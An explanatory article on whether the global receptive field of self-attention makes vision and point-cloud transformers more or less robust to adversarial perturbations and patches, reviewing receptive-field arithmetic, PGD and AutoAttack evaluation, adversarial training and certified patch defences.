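# Do global receptive fields in self-attention make transformers more fragile to adversarial inputs?

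## Self-attention, receptive fields and adversarial inputs

A transformer is a neural network built around self-attention, an operation that lets every part of an input influence every other part. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues designed the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and researchers have since applied it to images, 3D scans and much else. Like other neural networks, transformers are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered, often so slightly that nobody would notice, to make the model err. Researchers disagree about whether the all-to-all connections of self-attention make transformers more vulnerable.

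### Self-attention

A transformer operates on tokens, which are units of the input represented as vectors (lists of numbers). In text, a token is a word or a piece of one; in a 3D scan, it can be a single point. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) proposed the vision transformer, or ViT, which cuts an image into squares and treats each square as a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. A learned linear map turns each square's 768 colour values into a vector, and the model adds a second learned vector that encodes the square's position. One extra token, which corresponds to no part of the image, brings the total to 197. The model classifies the image from this token's final state.

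A self-attention layer updates all the tokens at once. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which yields three new vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve only to compare tokens with each other. The value is what a token contributes to the others. With the queries of all n tokens stacked as the rows of a matrix Q, the keys as K and the values as V, the output is

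softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of a query or key vector.

The product QKᵀ is an n × n table of scores. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product of token i's query and token j's key, which is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. If the components of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so its typical size grows with √d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a region where gradients almost vanish, which hampers training, so they divided the scores by √d. The softmax then exponentiates the scores in each row and divides the results by their sum, so a row of scores 2, 1, 0 becomes 0.67, 0.24, 0.09. The resulting attention weights in row i are the shares that each token contributes to token i's update. Multiplying by V averages the value vectors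 using these weights.

Attention weights depend on the tokens, whereas the weights of an ordinary filter stay fixed after training. Changing one token therefore alters both what it contributes (through its value) and how much it contributes (through its key). Because the exponential in softmax is never zero, every token contributes at least a little to every other.

A real layer runs several of these operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices, and combines their results. The original transformer had 8 heads per layer, and the base version of ViT has 12. The layer adds the combined result to each token's old vector. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, so tokens exchange information only through attention. Language models that generate text also mask the table of scores so that a token receives contributions only from itself and earlier tokens,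 but ViT has no such mask.

### Receptive fields

The receptive field of an internal feature is the part of the input that can affect that feature. The idea comes from work on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), whose filters each compute an output from a small neighbourhood.

Each output of a 3×3 filter depends on nine pixels. If a second 3×3 filter is stacked on top, each of its outputs depends on a 3×3 block of first-layer outputs, which widens the receptive field by one pixel on every side, to 5×5. A third filter makes it 7×7, as Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) pointed out in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. When the filters move one pixel at a time, the width of the receptive field is 1 plus the sum of (k − 1) over all layers, where k is the filter width. A CNN built this way would need 112 layers of 3×3 filters to span a 224-pixel image.

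Practical CNNs reach wide receptive fields in far fewer layers, because some of their layers move in steps of two or more pixels, and each such step multiplies the reach of every later filter. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) calculated the widths for common models in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. The receptive field is 212 pixels wide for Simonyan and Zisserman's VGG-16 and 483 pixels wide for the 50-layer ResNet, more than twice the width of the usual input.

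In global attention, each updated token is an average over every token in the input, so its receptive field is the whole image from the first attention layer on. Vaswani and colleagues describe this in terms of path length, the number of steps needed to link two positions. Path length is constant for global attention, but it grows with distance for ordinary convolutions, which need more layers to link positions that are farther apart. Local attention, which restricts each token to a neighbourhood, also needs more layers to link distant positions, but it lets experimenters change the receptive field while keeping the transformer.

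A ViT and a modern CNN therefore often differ more in how early their features cover the whole input than in whether they do. The receptive field also doesn't show how strongly each part of the input affects a feature. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that in CNNs the effective receptive field, the part that measurably affects a feature, fills only a fraction of the theoretical one.

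### Adversarial inputs and kinds of attack

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the change to an image that would most increase a network's prediction error. They found changes people could hardly perceive that made the network misclassify the image. The same change could make a second network, trained on different data, misclassify it too.

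In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a weighted sum to explain why such small changes can alter a model's prediction. Suppose a unit adds up n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who may shift each input by at most ε can move the sum by εmn by shifting every input in the direction of its weight's sign. For a fixed ε, this effect grows with n, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

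Attacks differ in what the attacker may change. A norm-bounded attack may change every pixel by at most ε, so the altered image x̃ and the original x must satisfy ‖x̃ − x‖∞ ≤ ε. With pixel values between 0 and 1, common choices of ε are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). Some studies instead limit the Euclidean length of the whole change.

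A patch attack can change the pixels in a small region of an image by any amount, but leaves the rest of the image unchanged. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) optimised a printable sticker over many images, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work almost anywhere. VGG-16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence, but when the sticker was placed on the table, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. The sticker is clearly visible, as the attack does not need to be imperceptible. Other attacks optimise the patch for a single image and a location chosen in advance, as in *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022). If a patch of 16 by 16 pixels lines up with ViT's grid, it covers exactly one token, about 0.5% of the image.

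Point clouds allow further kinds of attack. A point cloud is a list of points in space, each with three coordinates, usually sampled from the surface of an object. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2018) described attacks that shift existing points slightly or place new ones near the object. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sorts attacks into shifting, adding and removing points. Shifting is close to a norm-bounded attack on an image, but it changes coordinates instead of pixel values. An attacker who adds points optimises their positions. An attacker who removes points, usually called dropping them, can score each point by its contribution to the classification and delete the highest-scoring ones. Adding and dropping have no direct counterpart in images, which have a fixed number of pixels. In a transformer that treats each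 point as a token, they change the number of tokens in the average.

### Finding an attack and measuring robustness

The standard way to find a norm-bounded attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the centre of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It starts from the original image or a random point near it. It computes the gradient of the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction is, with respect to every pixel. It moves each pixel a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, and then pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value. In symbols,

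xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL)),

where Π is the pulling back. These steps repeat, typically dozens of times. An older attack by Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε. PGD also finds patches: Lovisotto and colleagues applied the same loop to the patch's pixels alone and let them take any value from 0 to 1.

PGD needs the model's gradients, so it is a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the architecture and the trained weights. A black-box attacker doesn't have these and can only query the model or attack a substitute. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts the input against one model and uses it on another.

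Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack, and it can vary widely with the attack. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, tested a large ViT on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031. Its clean accuracy was 99.1%. Of the images it had classified correctly, it still got 56.3% right after FGSM, 1.2% after PGD, and none after a version of PGD that adapts its own step size. Yet images crafted against a large CNN fooled the ViT only 5.7% of the time. A good score against transferred attacks may mean only that the two models fail on different inputs.

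Robust accuracy is also an upper limit, because it counts the inputs on which a particular attack failed, and a better attack may succeed. Certified robustness avoids this problem by proving that no attack of a stated kind can change the prediction on a given input. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on single images, found that the final losses were nearly all alike, and conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This was too optimistic for some models. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that plain PGD can fail because its step size is fixed, or because the model is so confident that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow.

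Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and use different losses, the third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. An input counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. One published defence got 89% of test images right under the first PGD version and none under the second. For 48 of 49 models with no random component, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the gap exceeded ten percentage points. A PGD score alone therefore deserves some suspicion, especially when it is surprisingly high. AutoAttack covers only norm-bounded attacks, so patch attacks and point dropping need separate tests.

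### Adversarial training

The most dependable defence against norm-bounded attacks has been adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked inputs generated as training goes along. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the model's weights, x is an input, y is its correct label, and S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the worst allowed version of each input. In practice, each training step uses PGD to alter a batch of images and then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered batch.

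Adversarial training makes models more robust but lowers their accuracy on clean images. Croce and Hein measured the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues at 87% clean accuracy and 44% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255. Many models without adversarial training exceed 95% on clean images but fall to zero under attack. The benefit also depends on S, the set of perturbations allowed in training, so training against small changes to every pixel does not guarantee robustness to a sticker. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify clean images, so comparing a large model with a small one can mislead.

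### The question

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about how global self-attention affects robustness. Lovisotto and colleagues attribute a "major vulnerability" to adversarial patches to attention's global reasoning, and they cite earlier work that credited it with making ViTs robust. Comparing an off-the-shelf ViT with an off-the-shelf CNN will not settle the question, because the two usually differ in many ways besides their receptive fields. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, for instance, got their best results by first training ViTs on 14 million to 300 million images. A fair test would hold the data, training method, model size and attack strength fixed, and would check that clean accuracy stayed about the same.

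The kind of attack matters just as much. An adversarial patch can affect only features whose receptive fields overlap it, so narrow receptive fields put a hard limit on how many features the attacker can reach. They put no such limit on a norm-bounded attack, which can perturb the whole image. The question is therefore whether a wider receptive field lowers robust accuracy when other things are equal, and against which attacks.

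## The argument that a wider receptive field makes a model more fragile

The case against global attention has four steps:

1. Global attention gives each feature a wider receptive field than local operations do.
2. A change to one element of the input can therefore alter every feature.
3. The more features an attacker can alter, the easier it is to force a wrong output.
4. Other things equal, a model with global attention is therefore more fragile than one built from local operations.

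The first two steps follow almost directly from how attention works. The third needs evidence, and the conclusion's "other things equal" condition is hard to satisfy in practice.

### Where the claim comes from

The wording comes from *Adversarially Robust 3D Point Cloud Recognition Using Self-Supervisions* (2021), in which Sun, Cao and colleagues found that a network that builds features from each point's nearest neighbours resisted attacks better than PCT, a transformer. To explain this, they wrote that self-attention increases a model's capacity but also enlarges its receptive field. Because changing one point in PCT can affect the features of all the others, they suggested, attention could "potentially increase the model's fragility". They didn't test this explanation by varying PCT's receptive field.

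Sun and colleagues cite *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) for the claim about fragility. That paper presents a defence against adversarial patches, and all the models in it are CNNs. Xiang and colleagues also assumed an attacker who can alter only one small region, whereas Sun and colleagues mainly used an attack that may shift all 1,024 points of a cloud slightly. The citation therefore supports the claim only by analogy.

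Other researchers have since made similar arguments about different tasks. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) links wider receptive fields to greater vulnerability in models that label every pixel, and attributes this mainly to attention. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, applies the idea to language models that look for intrusions in network traffic. Li argues that attention spreads a change in one traffic feature to the representations of all the others, while decision trees keep it isolated.

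Li calls this a hypothesis, and the results are mixed. Compared with a strong decision-tree model, the language models were more vulnerable on two datasets, about equally vulnerable on two and less vulnerable on one. They used attention on all five, so attention alone can't explain why the results differ between datasets. Li suggests another cause, which is that a small change to a number can alter several tokens once the number is written as text.

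### How many features a patch can reach

Xiang and colleagues began by attacking ResNet-50. This CNN turns an image into a grid of local features, and its final class scores are the average of the scores that each feature would give by itself. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a patch covering 3% of the pixels raised the share of wrong local predictions from 15.3% to 56.4% and made 99.1% of the whole-image predictions wrong. The researchers attributed these errors to the patch lying inside the receptive fields of most local features and producing a few enormous scores that dominated the average. The experiment tested only ResNet-50, so it offers no comparison with a network that has narrow receptive fields.

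The number of features that a patch can reach depends on the patch width p, the receptive field width r and the stride s, which is the distance between the centres of neighbouring fields. Along one side of the grid, the maximum is

w = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. To check this, suppose that field number i covers pixels is to is + r − 1, and that the patch covers pixels a to a + p − 1. The two overlap exactly when is lies between a − r + 1 and a + p − 1. That range contains p + r − 1 whole numbers, of which at most ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉ are multiples of s. A square patch therefore reaches at most w² features.

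BagNet-17 is a variant of ResNet-50 that replaces many of the 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which shrinks the receptive field to 17 pixels. Its stride is 8, so a 224-pixel image gives 26 × 26 = 676 local features. A patch 32 pixels wide covers 2% of the image and affects at most (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6 features along each side, or 36 in total, which is 5.3% of the features.

ResNet-50 has a receptive field of 483 pixels, a stride of 32 and a grid of 7 × 7 = 49 features. The formula gives 17 features per side for the same patch, more than the grid's 7, so the patch reaches all 49. Even a single altered pixel would reach them all, because each field extends 241 pixels in every direction from its centre and the image is only 224 pixels wide.

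By this measure, ResNet-50 is as exposed as a ViT, because in both models a single altered pixel is in the receptive field of every final feature. The argument distinguishes networks by the width of their receptive fields, and many ordinary CNNs have wide ones.

A patch inside a feature's receptive field may also have little effect on the feature. Xiang and colleagues note that a CNN feature depends far more on the centre of its receptive field than on the edges. In their ImageNette attack, 43.6% of ResNet-50's local predictions were still correct, even though the patch was in the receptive field of every one.

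### Masking and the certificate

A narrow receptive field confines the damage to a small block of features, which the defence then tries to remove. BagNet-17 produces a 26 × 26 map of evidence scores for each class. In each map, the defence sets negative scores to zero, deletes the w × w window with the highest total and adds up the rest. It predicts the class with the largest remaining total.

This procedure limits how much evidence any patch can leave for a wrong class. Suppose the class has total evidence t outside the block that the patch reaches, and the attacker creates evidence e inside it. The defence deletes the window with the highest total, e′, which is at least as large as e. The remaining evidence is t + e − e′, which can't exceed t, however high the attacker pushes the scores inside the block.

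For the correct class, the worst case is that the attacker wipes out all the evidence in the block and the defence then deletes the best remaining window. Suppose 60 units of evidence survive both losses, and no wrong class has more than 50 outside the block. The defended model then classifies the image correctly whatever the patch contains. If the same comparison succeeds for every possible patch position, the image is certified. Xiang and colleagues obtained these results with BagNet-17:

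| Images | Patch size (share of pixels) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 1% | 95.2% | 89.0% |
| ImageNette | 2% | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| ImageNette | 3% | 94.8% | 83.0% |
| ImageNet | 1% | 55.1% | 32.3% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| ImageNet | 3% | 54.1% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4% | 84.5% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 83.9% | 47.3% |

The cost in clean accuracy is small on ImageNette, where an undefended ResNet-50 reaches 99.6%, but large on ImageNet, where it reaches 76.1%.

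The narrow receptive field only partly explains the certificates. When Xiang and colleagues turned off the masking, certified accuracy on ImageNette fell from 86.7% to zero, because a few features with unlimited scores can still control the total. On ImageNet, masking the network's strongest evidence during training raised certified accuracy from 13.3% to 26.0%, with the same receptive field.

Narrowing the field further had mixed effects. Against a patch covering 2% of the image on ImageNette, networks with fields of 9, 17 and 33 pixels had certified accuracies of 82.8%, 86.7% and 86.0%. Against a 6.2% patch on CIFAR-10, the certified accuracies were 37.5%, 26.8% and 20.6%. The narrowest field did best there but had the lowest clean accuracy, 75.0% compared with 87.9% for the widest. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on robustness. It measures how much a defender can prove with a narrow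 field, and a model without a proof may still resist many patches.

### The argument that a wide view protects a model

*In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) reports that researchers first thought a global receptive field might make ViTs more robust, but later studies had more mixed results. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021), one of the favourable early studies, found ViTs more robust than CNNs to norm-bounded attacks, but its plain ViTs had been trained on a larger dataset than the CNNs.

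This expectation is based on the idea that a feature computed from the whole input can still use the intact regions when an attacker damages one of them. It can also give less weight to content that doesn't fit its surroundings. A feature computed only from the damaged region has no other information to use.

Experiments with missing image regions lend this some support. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) divided images into 196 squares and blacked out some of them, chosen at random, from the foreground, or from the background. DeiT transformers were more robust to this than ResNet-50. *Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) reports the same advantage for a later set of vision transformers.

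Black squares are much easier to ignore than a patch optimised to mislead, though. ResNet-50's final features also have receptive fields covering the whole image, so field width can't explain why it did worse. Narrow-field networks tolerate missing regions too. When Xiang and colleagues deleted a 6 × 6 block of BagNet-17's features, trying every position, average accuracy on ImageNette fell only from 95.9% to 95.8%. Any model that adds up evidence from many places has this redundancy. To add robustness, a wide field would have to do something more, such as repair damaged features before the model combines them.

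Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) argue more directly for spreading attention widely. Their method, also called *PatchGuard*, detects and locates anomalies in industrial and medical images. They argue that a layer is harder to attack when each token draws on many others than when it draws on a few. In their derivation, an attacker who wants to change the layer's output by a given amount may need a larger input change if attention is spread out. The derivation only gives an upper limit on the change required, so it doesn't rule out a smaller one that works. Spreading attention also dilutes a change to one token but not a coordinated change to all of them. Attention weights sum to 1, so if they stay fixed, adding the same vector to every token's value shifts every average by that full vector.

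The experiment by Nafez and colleagues is more persuasive. They added a term to the training loss that pushes the last layer's attention weights to be more equal, and trained models adversarially with and without it. They scored each model by how often it rates a random anomalous image as more anomalous than a random normal one, so guessing would score 50%. Under a 1,000-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255, the extra term raised the score from 60.7% to 71.1% on industrial images and from 72.0% to 81.0% on brain scans. Scores on unattacked images fell by about one point. When the term was weighted five times as heavily, the score on industrial images dropped back to 64.1% under attack and fell to 80.1% without one. All these models have a global receptive field, so the differences came from how training distributed the attention within it.

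### Four separate influences on fragility

The two arguments conflict partly because "fragile" can refer to the effects of four properties: receptive field, strength of influence, capacity and number of input dimensions.

Strength of influence is how far a feature moves when an input in its receptive field changes. Suppose two models each have 100 inputs and 100 features. Each feature copies a different input in the narrow model and averages all 100 inputs in the wide model. An attacker who adds 1 to a single input moves one feature by 1 in the narrow model and all 100 features by 0.01 in the wide model. The average over the features moves by 0.01 in both. Adding ε to every input moves every feature by ε in both models.

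In this example the wide field only spreads the damage out. That still matters to a defender, because masking can remove one badly wrong feature but not 100 slightly wrong ones. If the wide features were sums instead of averages, each would move 100 times as far under either attack, even though the receptive field would be the same. The number of altered features is therefore a poor guide to fragility unless one also knows how far they move and how the model combines them.

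Capacity is the range of functions that a model can learn. *PatchCURE* (2023), a later patch defence, notes that larger receptive fields normally come with larger capacity, so a comparison can easily confuse their effects. Capacity also affects robustness on its own. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) varied the number of filters in each layer of a CNN, which leaves the receptive field unchanged. With adversarial training, larger versions were consistently more robust to single-step attacks and usually to repeated-step attacks, but without adversarial training, robustness peaked at a particular size.

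An input with more dimensions gives the attacker more values to change. Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted sum shows why this can help a norm-bounded attacker, and *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) treats image size as a separate factor in robustness. Resolution also changes how much of the image a given field width covers. Xiang and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 192 pixels wide for BagNet-17, so its 17-pixel field spans less than three of the original pixels.

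### Evidence that would isolate the receptive field

*Towards Robust Rain Removal Against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) comes close to a fair test of this argument. It examines a CNN that removes rain from photographs, using blocks of three parallel filter paths. The filters in the second and third paths sample pixels spaced further apart, which widens their receptive fields. Removing the widest path made the network less robust. On one dataset, the similarity between its output under attack and the correct image fell from 0.34 to 0.27, where 1 means identical. Results on unattacked images barely changed. This counts against the claim that a wider receptive field makes a model more fragile, but removing the path also removed its weights, which reduced the network's capacity. Narrowing the spacing in that path instead would have shrunk the receptive field while keeping every weight.

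Transformers make such a test easier because the query, key and value matrices are the same size whether a token attends to 9 squares or to all 196, so an experimenter can restrict attention by masking the table of scores, without changing the number of weights or the input. Stacking layers could spoil the comparison, because twelve layers of 3 × 3 neighbourhoods reach 12 squares in every direction, nearly the full width of ViT's 14 × 14 grid. The extra classification token could also spoil it by carrying information between distant squares, unless it attends to them only at the end.

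Besides using the usual controls, the experimenter would have to measure how strongly the features respond to a change in the input. If wider windows still lowered robust accuracy among models whose features respond equally strongly, the receptive field itself would be the likely cause. If the difference disappeared, the strength of that response would be the better explanation.

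## Whether attention sees more of the input than convolution

The argument's first step, that global attention gives features a wider receptive field than convolution does, is true in early layers, but in late layers many CNNs have fields that are just as wide. The answer also depends on whether one measures the theoretical field or the effective field, which is the part of the input that measurably affects a feature.

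### How soon convolution covers an image

For networks whose layers move in steps of any size, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* gives the width of the theoretical field as

r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) · s₁s₂…sₗ₋₁,

where kₗ is the filter width in layer l and s₁ to sₗ₋₁ are the step sizes of the layers before it. In ResNet-50, neighbouring positions are 1 pixel apart for the opening 7×7 filter and 2 pixels apart for the pooling layer that follows, which is 3 positions wide. They are 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels apart for successive groups of three, four, six and three 3×3 filters. The width is therefore

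1 + 6 + 4 + 24 + 64 + 192 + 192 = 483 pixels.

By the same sum, the field is only 99 pixels wide after seven of the sixteen 3×3 filters. It passes 224 pixels at the eleventh, which is enough for a feature in the middle of the image to depend on all of it. A feature near a corner needs a field nearly 450 pixels wide, because it has to reach almost 224 pixels in one direction. The field reaches that width only at the last filter, whereas a ViT covers the whole image from its first attention layer.

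Many other convolutional networks, like ResNet-50, have receptive fields wider than the 224-pixel input. The same calculation gives 315 pixels for MobileNet, a network small enough for phones, 1,027 for the 101-layer ResNet and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2. Only the older VGG-16 and AlexNet (195 pixels) fall short of 224. Across these networks, accuracy on ImageNet rises roughly with the logarithm of the receptive field's width. The networks differ in many other ways, but the trend suggests that narrowing the receptive field in an experiment may reduce clean accuracy too.

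### How much of the field has an effect

A pixel influences a feature through the paths that connect them across the filters, and central pixels have more of these paths. In a stack of three 3×3 filters with every weight equal to 1, the seven pixels along one axis of the receptive field have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths to the output. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so the centre pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one.

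Luo and colleagues measured a pixel's influence by the gradient, which is how much the feature changes per small change in the pixel. They proved that in deep stacks of this kind the influence approaches a bell curve around the centre. For n layers of filters of width k, the standard deviation of the curve is

√(n(k² − 1)/12).

The width of the effective receptive field grows with the square root of the depth, while the theoretical width grows in proportion to the depth, so the effective field takes up a shrinking share of the theoretical one. In a stack of 112 layers of 3×3 filters, whose theoretical field just spans a 224-pixel image, the influence of input pixels on an output would have a standard deviation of 8.6 pixels along each axis, and about 95% of it would come from the central 35 pixels.

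The proof covers simplified networks without the nonlinear steps of real ones, but Luo and colleagues found the same tendency in networks they trained. A ResNet for labelling street scenes had a theoretical field 505 pixels wide, but its effective field was only about 100 pixels wide before training and about 150 afterwards. A second ResNet, for CIFAR-10, had a theoretical field 74 pixels wide, but its effective field did not fill the 32-pixel-wide image. This is partly because ResNets use skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so shrink the effective field. Filters that move in larger steps or sample pixels further apart enlarge it.

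These gradients show where a CNN is most sensitive to small changes in inputs that no attacker has optimised. An unrestricted patch near the edge of its receptive field could affect the output more than the gradients suggest.

### Where trained vision transformers attend

Global attention links all tokens directly, so any preference for nearby tokens has to come from training. To measure this preference, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced attention distance, the attention-weighted average distance between a token and the tokens that contribute to its update.

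Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, calculated this distance for each head over 5,000 images. In the lowest layers of ViTs trained on 300 million images, some heads had short distances and others drew on the whole image. In the highest layers, all heads were global. A ViT seems to need enough data to learn local heads. When the two largest models were trained on ImageNet alone, they did not develop local heads in their early layers and classified images much less accurately.

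Raghu and colleagues then compared effective fields, using gradients as Luo and colleagues had. The fields in the ViT's lower layers were larger than those in the ResNet's, and they became much more global about halfway through the network, whereas the ResNet's grew gradually. Each ViT feature still depended strongly on its own square of the image, because skip connections add the token's old vector to the layer's output. Before this addition, the output of the attention layers depended far less on the token's own square. *MFil-Mamba* (2026) reports a similar contrast between whole models. The effective field was highly local for ResNet-50, but global with a strong centre for DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. So a ViT's effective field is usually wider than a CNN's, even where both theoretical fields cover the image.

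Attention distance changes with depth in more varied ways than these early results suggest. *Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports that it rises with depth in the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained a 24-layer ViT with the recipe of DINOv3, a recent encoder that learns from images without labels, and found that attention was most local around layer 11 and broadened in later layers. They also trained a version that started with four layers and gained more by copying existing ones. It ended with the same architecture, but its most local attention was in layers 3 to 6.

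Training data can have an even larger effect. In *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026), Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained a small ViT on CIFAR-100 with and without CutMix, a technique that pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. All versions had the same theoretical receptive field. They measured attention distance as a fraction of the token grid's diagonal, so perfectly even attention on their 8 × 8 grid would score roughly 0.4. The most local head scored at least 0.21 in every version without CutMix, but 0.024 or less in every version with it, about a quarter of the distance to the neighbouring square.

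Training also affects receptive fields measured from gradients. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) reports that these fields widened from layer to layer in trained ViTs but hardly at all in untrained ones.

At high resolution, most of the attention can go to distant tokens even though each of them gets very little. In *MEROS*, Yu, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied two layers of a DINOv3 encoder on five photographs 2,048 pixels wide, each divided into 16,384 squares with one token per square. They compared the attention within a token's own tile of 16 × 16 squares with the attention outside it. The tile held 1.6% of the tokens and received a median of 6% to 16% of the attention, depending on the layer and photograph. The squares outside received 72% to 90%, and the rest went to a few extra tokens that correspond to no part of the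 image. A token inside the tile received 4.3 to 13.5 times as much attention as one outside, but there were 63 times as many tokens outside.

If 80% of the attention goes to the 16,128 squares outside the tile, each gets 0.005% on average. Five photographs are a small sample, but with shares this small, a large attention distance doesn't by itself make any single distant token influential. The distance matters more if an attacker can change all the distant tokens together.

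### Windows that shift

The Swin Transformer, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, divides the grid of tokens into square windows and lets each token attend only to tokens in its own window. Every second layer shifts the windows by half their width, which lets information cross the borders (*Pixel-Level Transformers in Remote Sensing*, 2026). If the windows are four tokens wide, a border separates tokens 4 and 5 in the first layer. In the second layer, one window covers tokens 3 to 6, so token 5 can receive information that token 4 collected from tokens 1 to 3 in the first layer.

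Swin also merges each 2 × 2 block of tokens into one at three points in the network, which doubles the width of the area each window covers. On a 224-pixel image, the standard windows are 28 pixels wide at first, then 56, 112 and finally 224, so every token in the last stage attends to the whole image. Swin's theoretical receptive field grows in steps, much as a CNN's does, and *MFil-Mamba* describes Swin's effective receptive field as local.

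Other encoders alternate between the two kinds of attention. The Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects in images, repeats a group of seven windowed layers and one global layer four times, according to *A Distributed Framework for Privacy-Enhanced Vision Transformers on the Edge* (2025). Information crosses between windows only in the four global layers. *Unified Pix Token And Word Token Generative Language Model* (2026) reports that the image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, also has only four global layers. A comparison between "local" and "global" transformers can therefore be misleading unless it gives the receptive field at each depth.

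### Point clouds

The same distinction applies to the three networks that Sun and colleagues compared when they suggested that attention might make PCT fragile. All three pool the features of every point into a single list of numbers, from which a small network predicts the class. Each network's output can therefore depend on any point, and the networks differ in how they process the points before pooling.

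PointNet applies the same small network to each point separately, so before pooling, moving one point changes only that point's features. Pooling then takes the largest value of each of 1,024 features across the point cloud, so a point that supplies none of these maxima has no effect on the output.

The original PointNet has an exception to this separation. Its T-Nets compute a matrix from the whole cloud and multiply every point's features by it, which lets one point influence all the others early. Sun and colleagues compared the T-Net to a restricted form of self-attention. They removed the T-Net because attacks altered the matrix and made adversarial training unstable.

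DGCNN updates each point from its 20 nearest neighbours. For each neighbour, it combines the point's own features with the difference between the two points' features, and it keeps the largest result for each output feature. The first layer chooses neighbours that are close in space, but later layers choose them again by the similarity of their features, so the tips of an aeroplane's two wings can become neighbours despite being far apart. Even without such distant neighbours, the receptive field can grow quickly. Twenty neighbours with 20 neighbours each make up to 400 points after two layers, and a third layer could reach all 1,024 points in the input. Overlap between neighbourhoods usually slows this growth.

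PCT applies attention to the entire cloud. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Target-Guided Adversarial Point Cloud Transformer Towards Recognition Against Real-world Corruptions*, contrast it with Point Transformer, which limits attention to each point's neighbourhood. The version of PCT that Sun and colleagues tested has two neighbourhood layers like those of DGCNN, with 32 neighbours per point, followed by four attention layers. Any point can therefore affect all the others from the third layer onwards, whatever the shape of the object. DGCNN can also reach the whole cloud at that depth, but whether it does depends on the object's shape and on which points have similar features. The theoretical receptive fields of the two models therefore differ less sharply than the labels "local" and "global" suggest.

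### Weights that change with the input

Attention mixes distant parts of the input earlier than convolution does, and its weights depend on the tokens, some of which an attacker may control. A convolutional filter's weights are fixed, but Luo and colleagues point out that a CNN's gradients still depend on the input. ReLU, the usual nonlinear step, replaces negative values with zero and so blocks some paths from pixel to feature. In DGCNN, moving a point can also change which points count as its neighbours. But a convolutional filter cannot reach beyond its neighbourhood whatever the pixel values, whereas a global attention head can move its weight from the nearest token to the farthest within a single layer.

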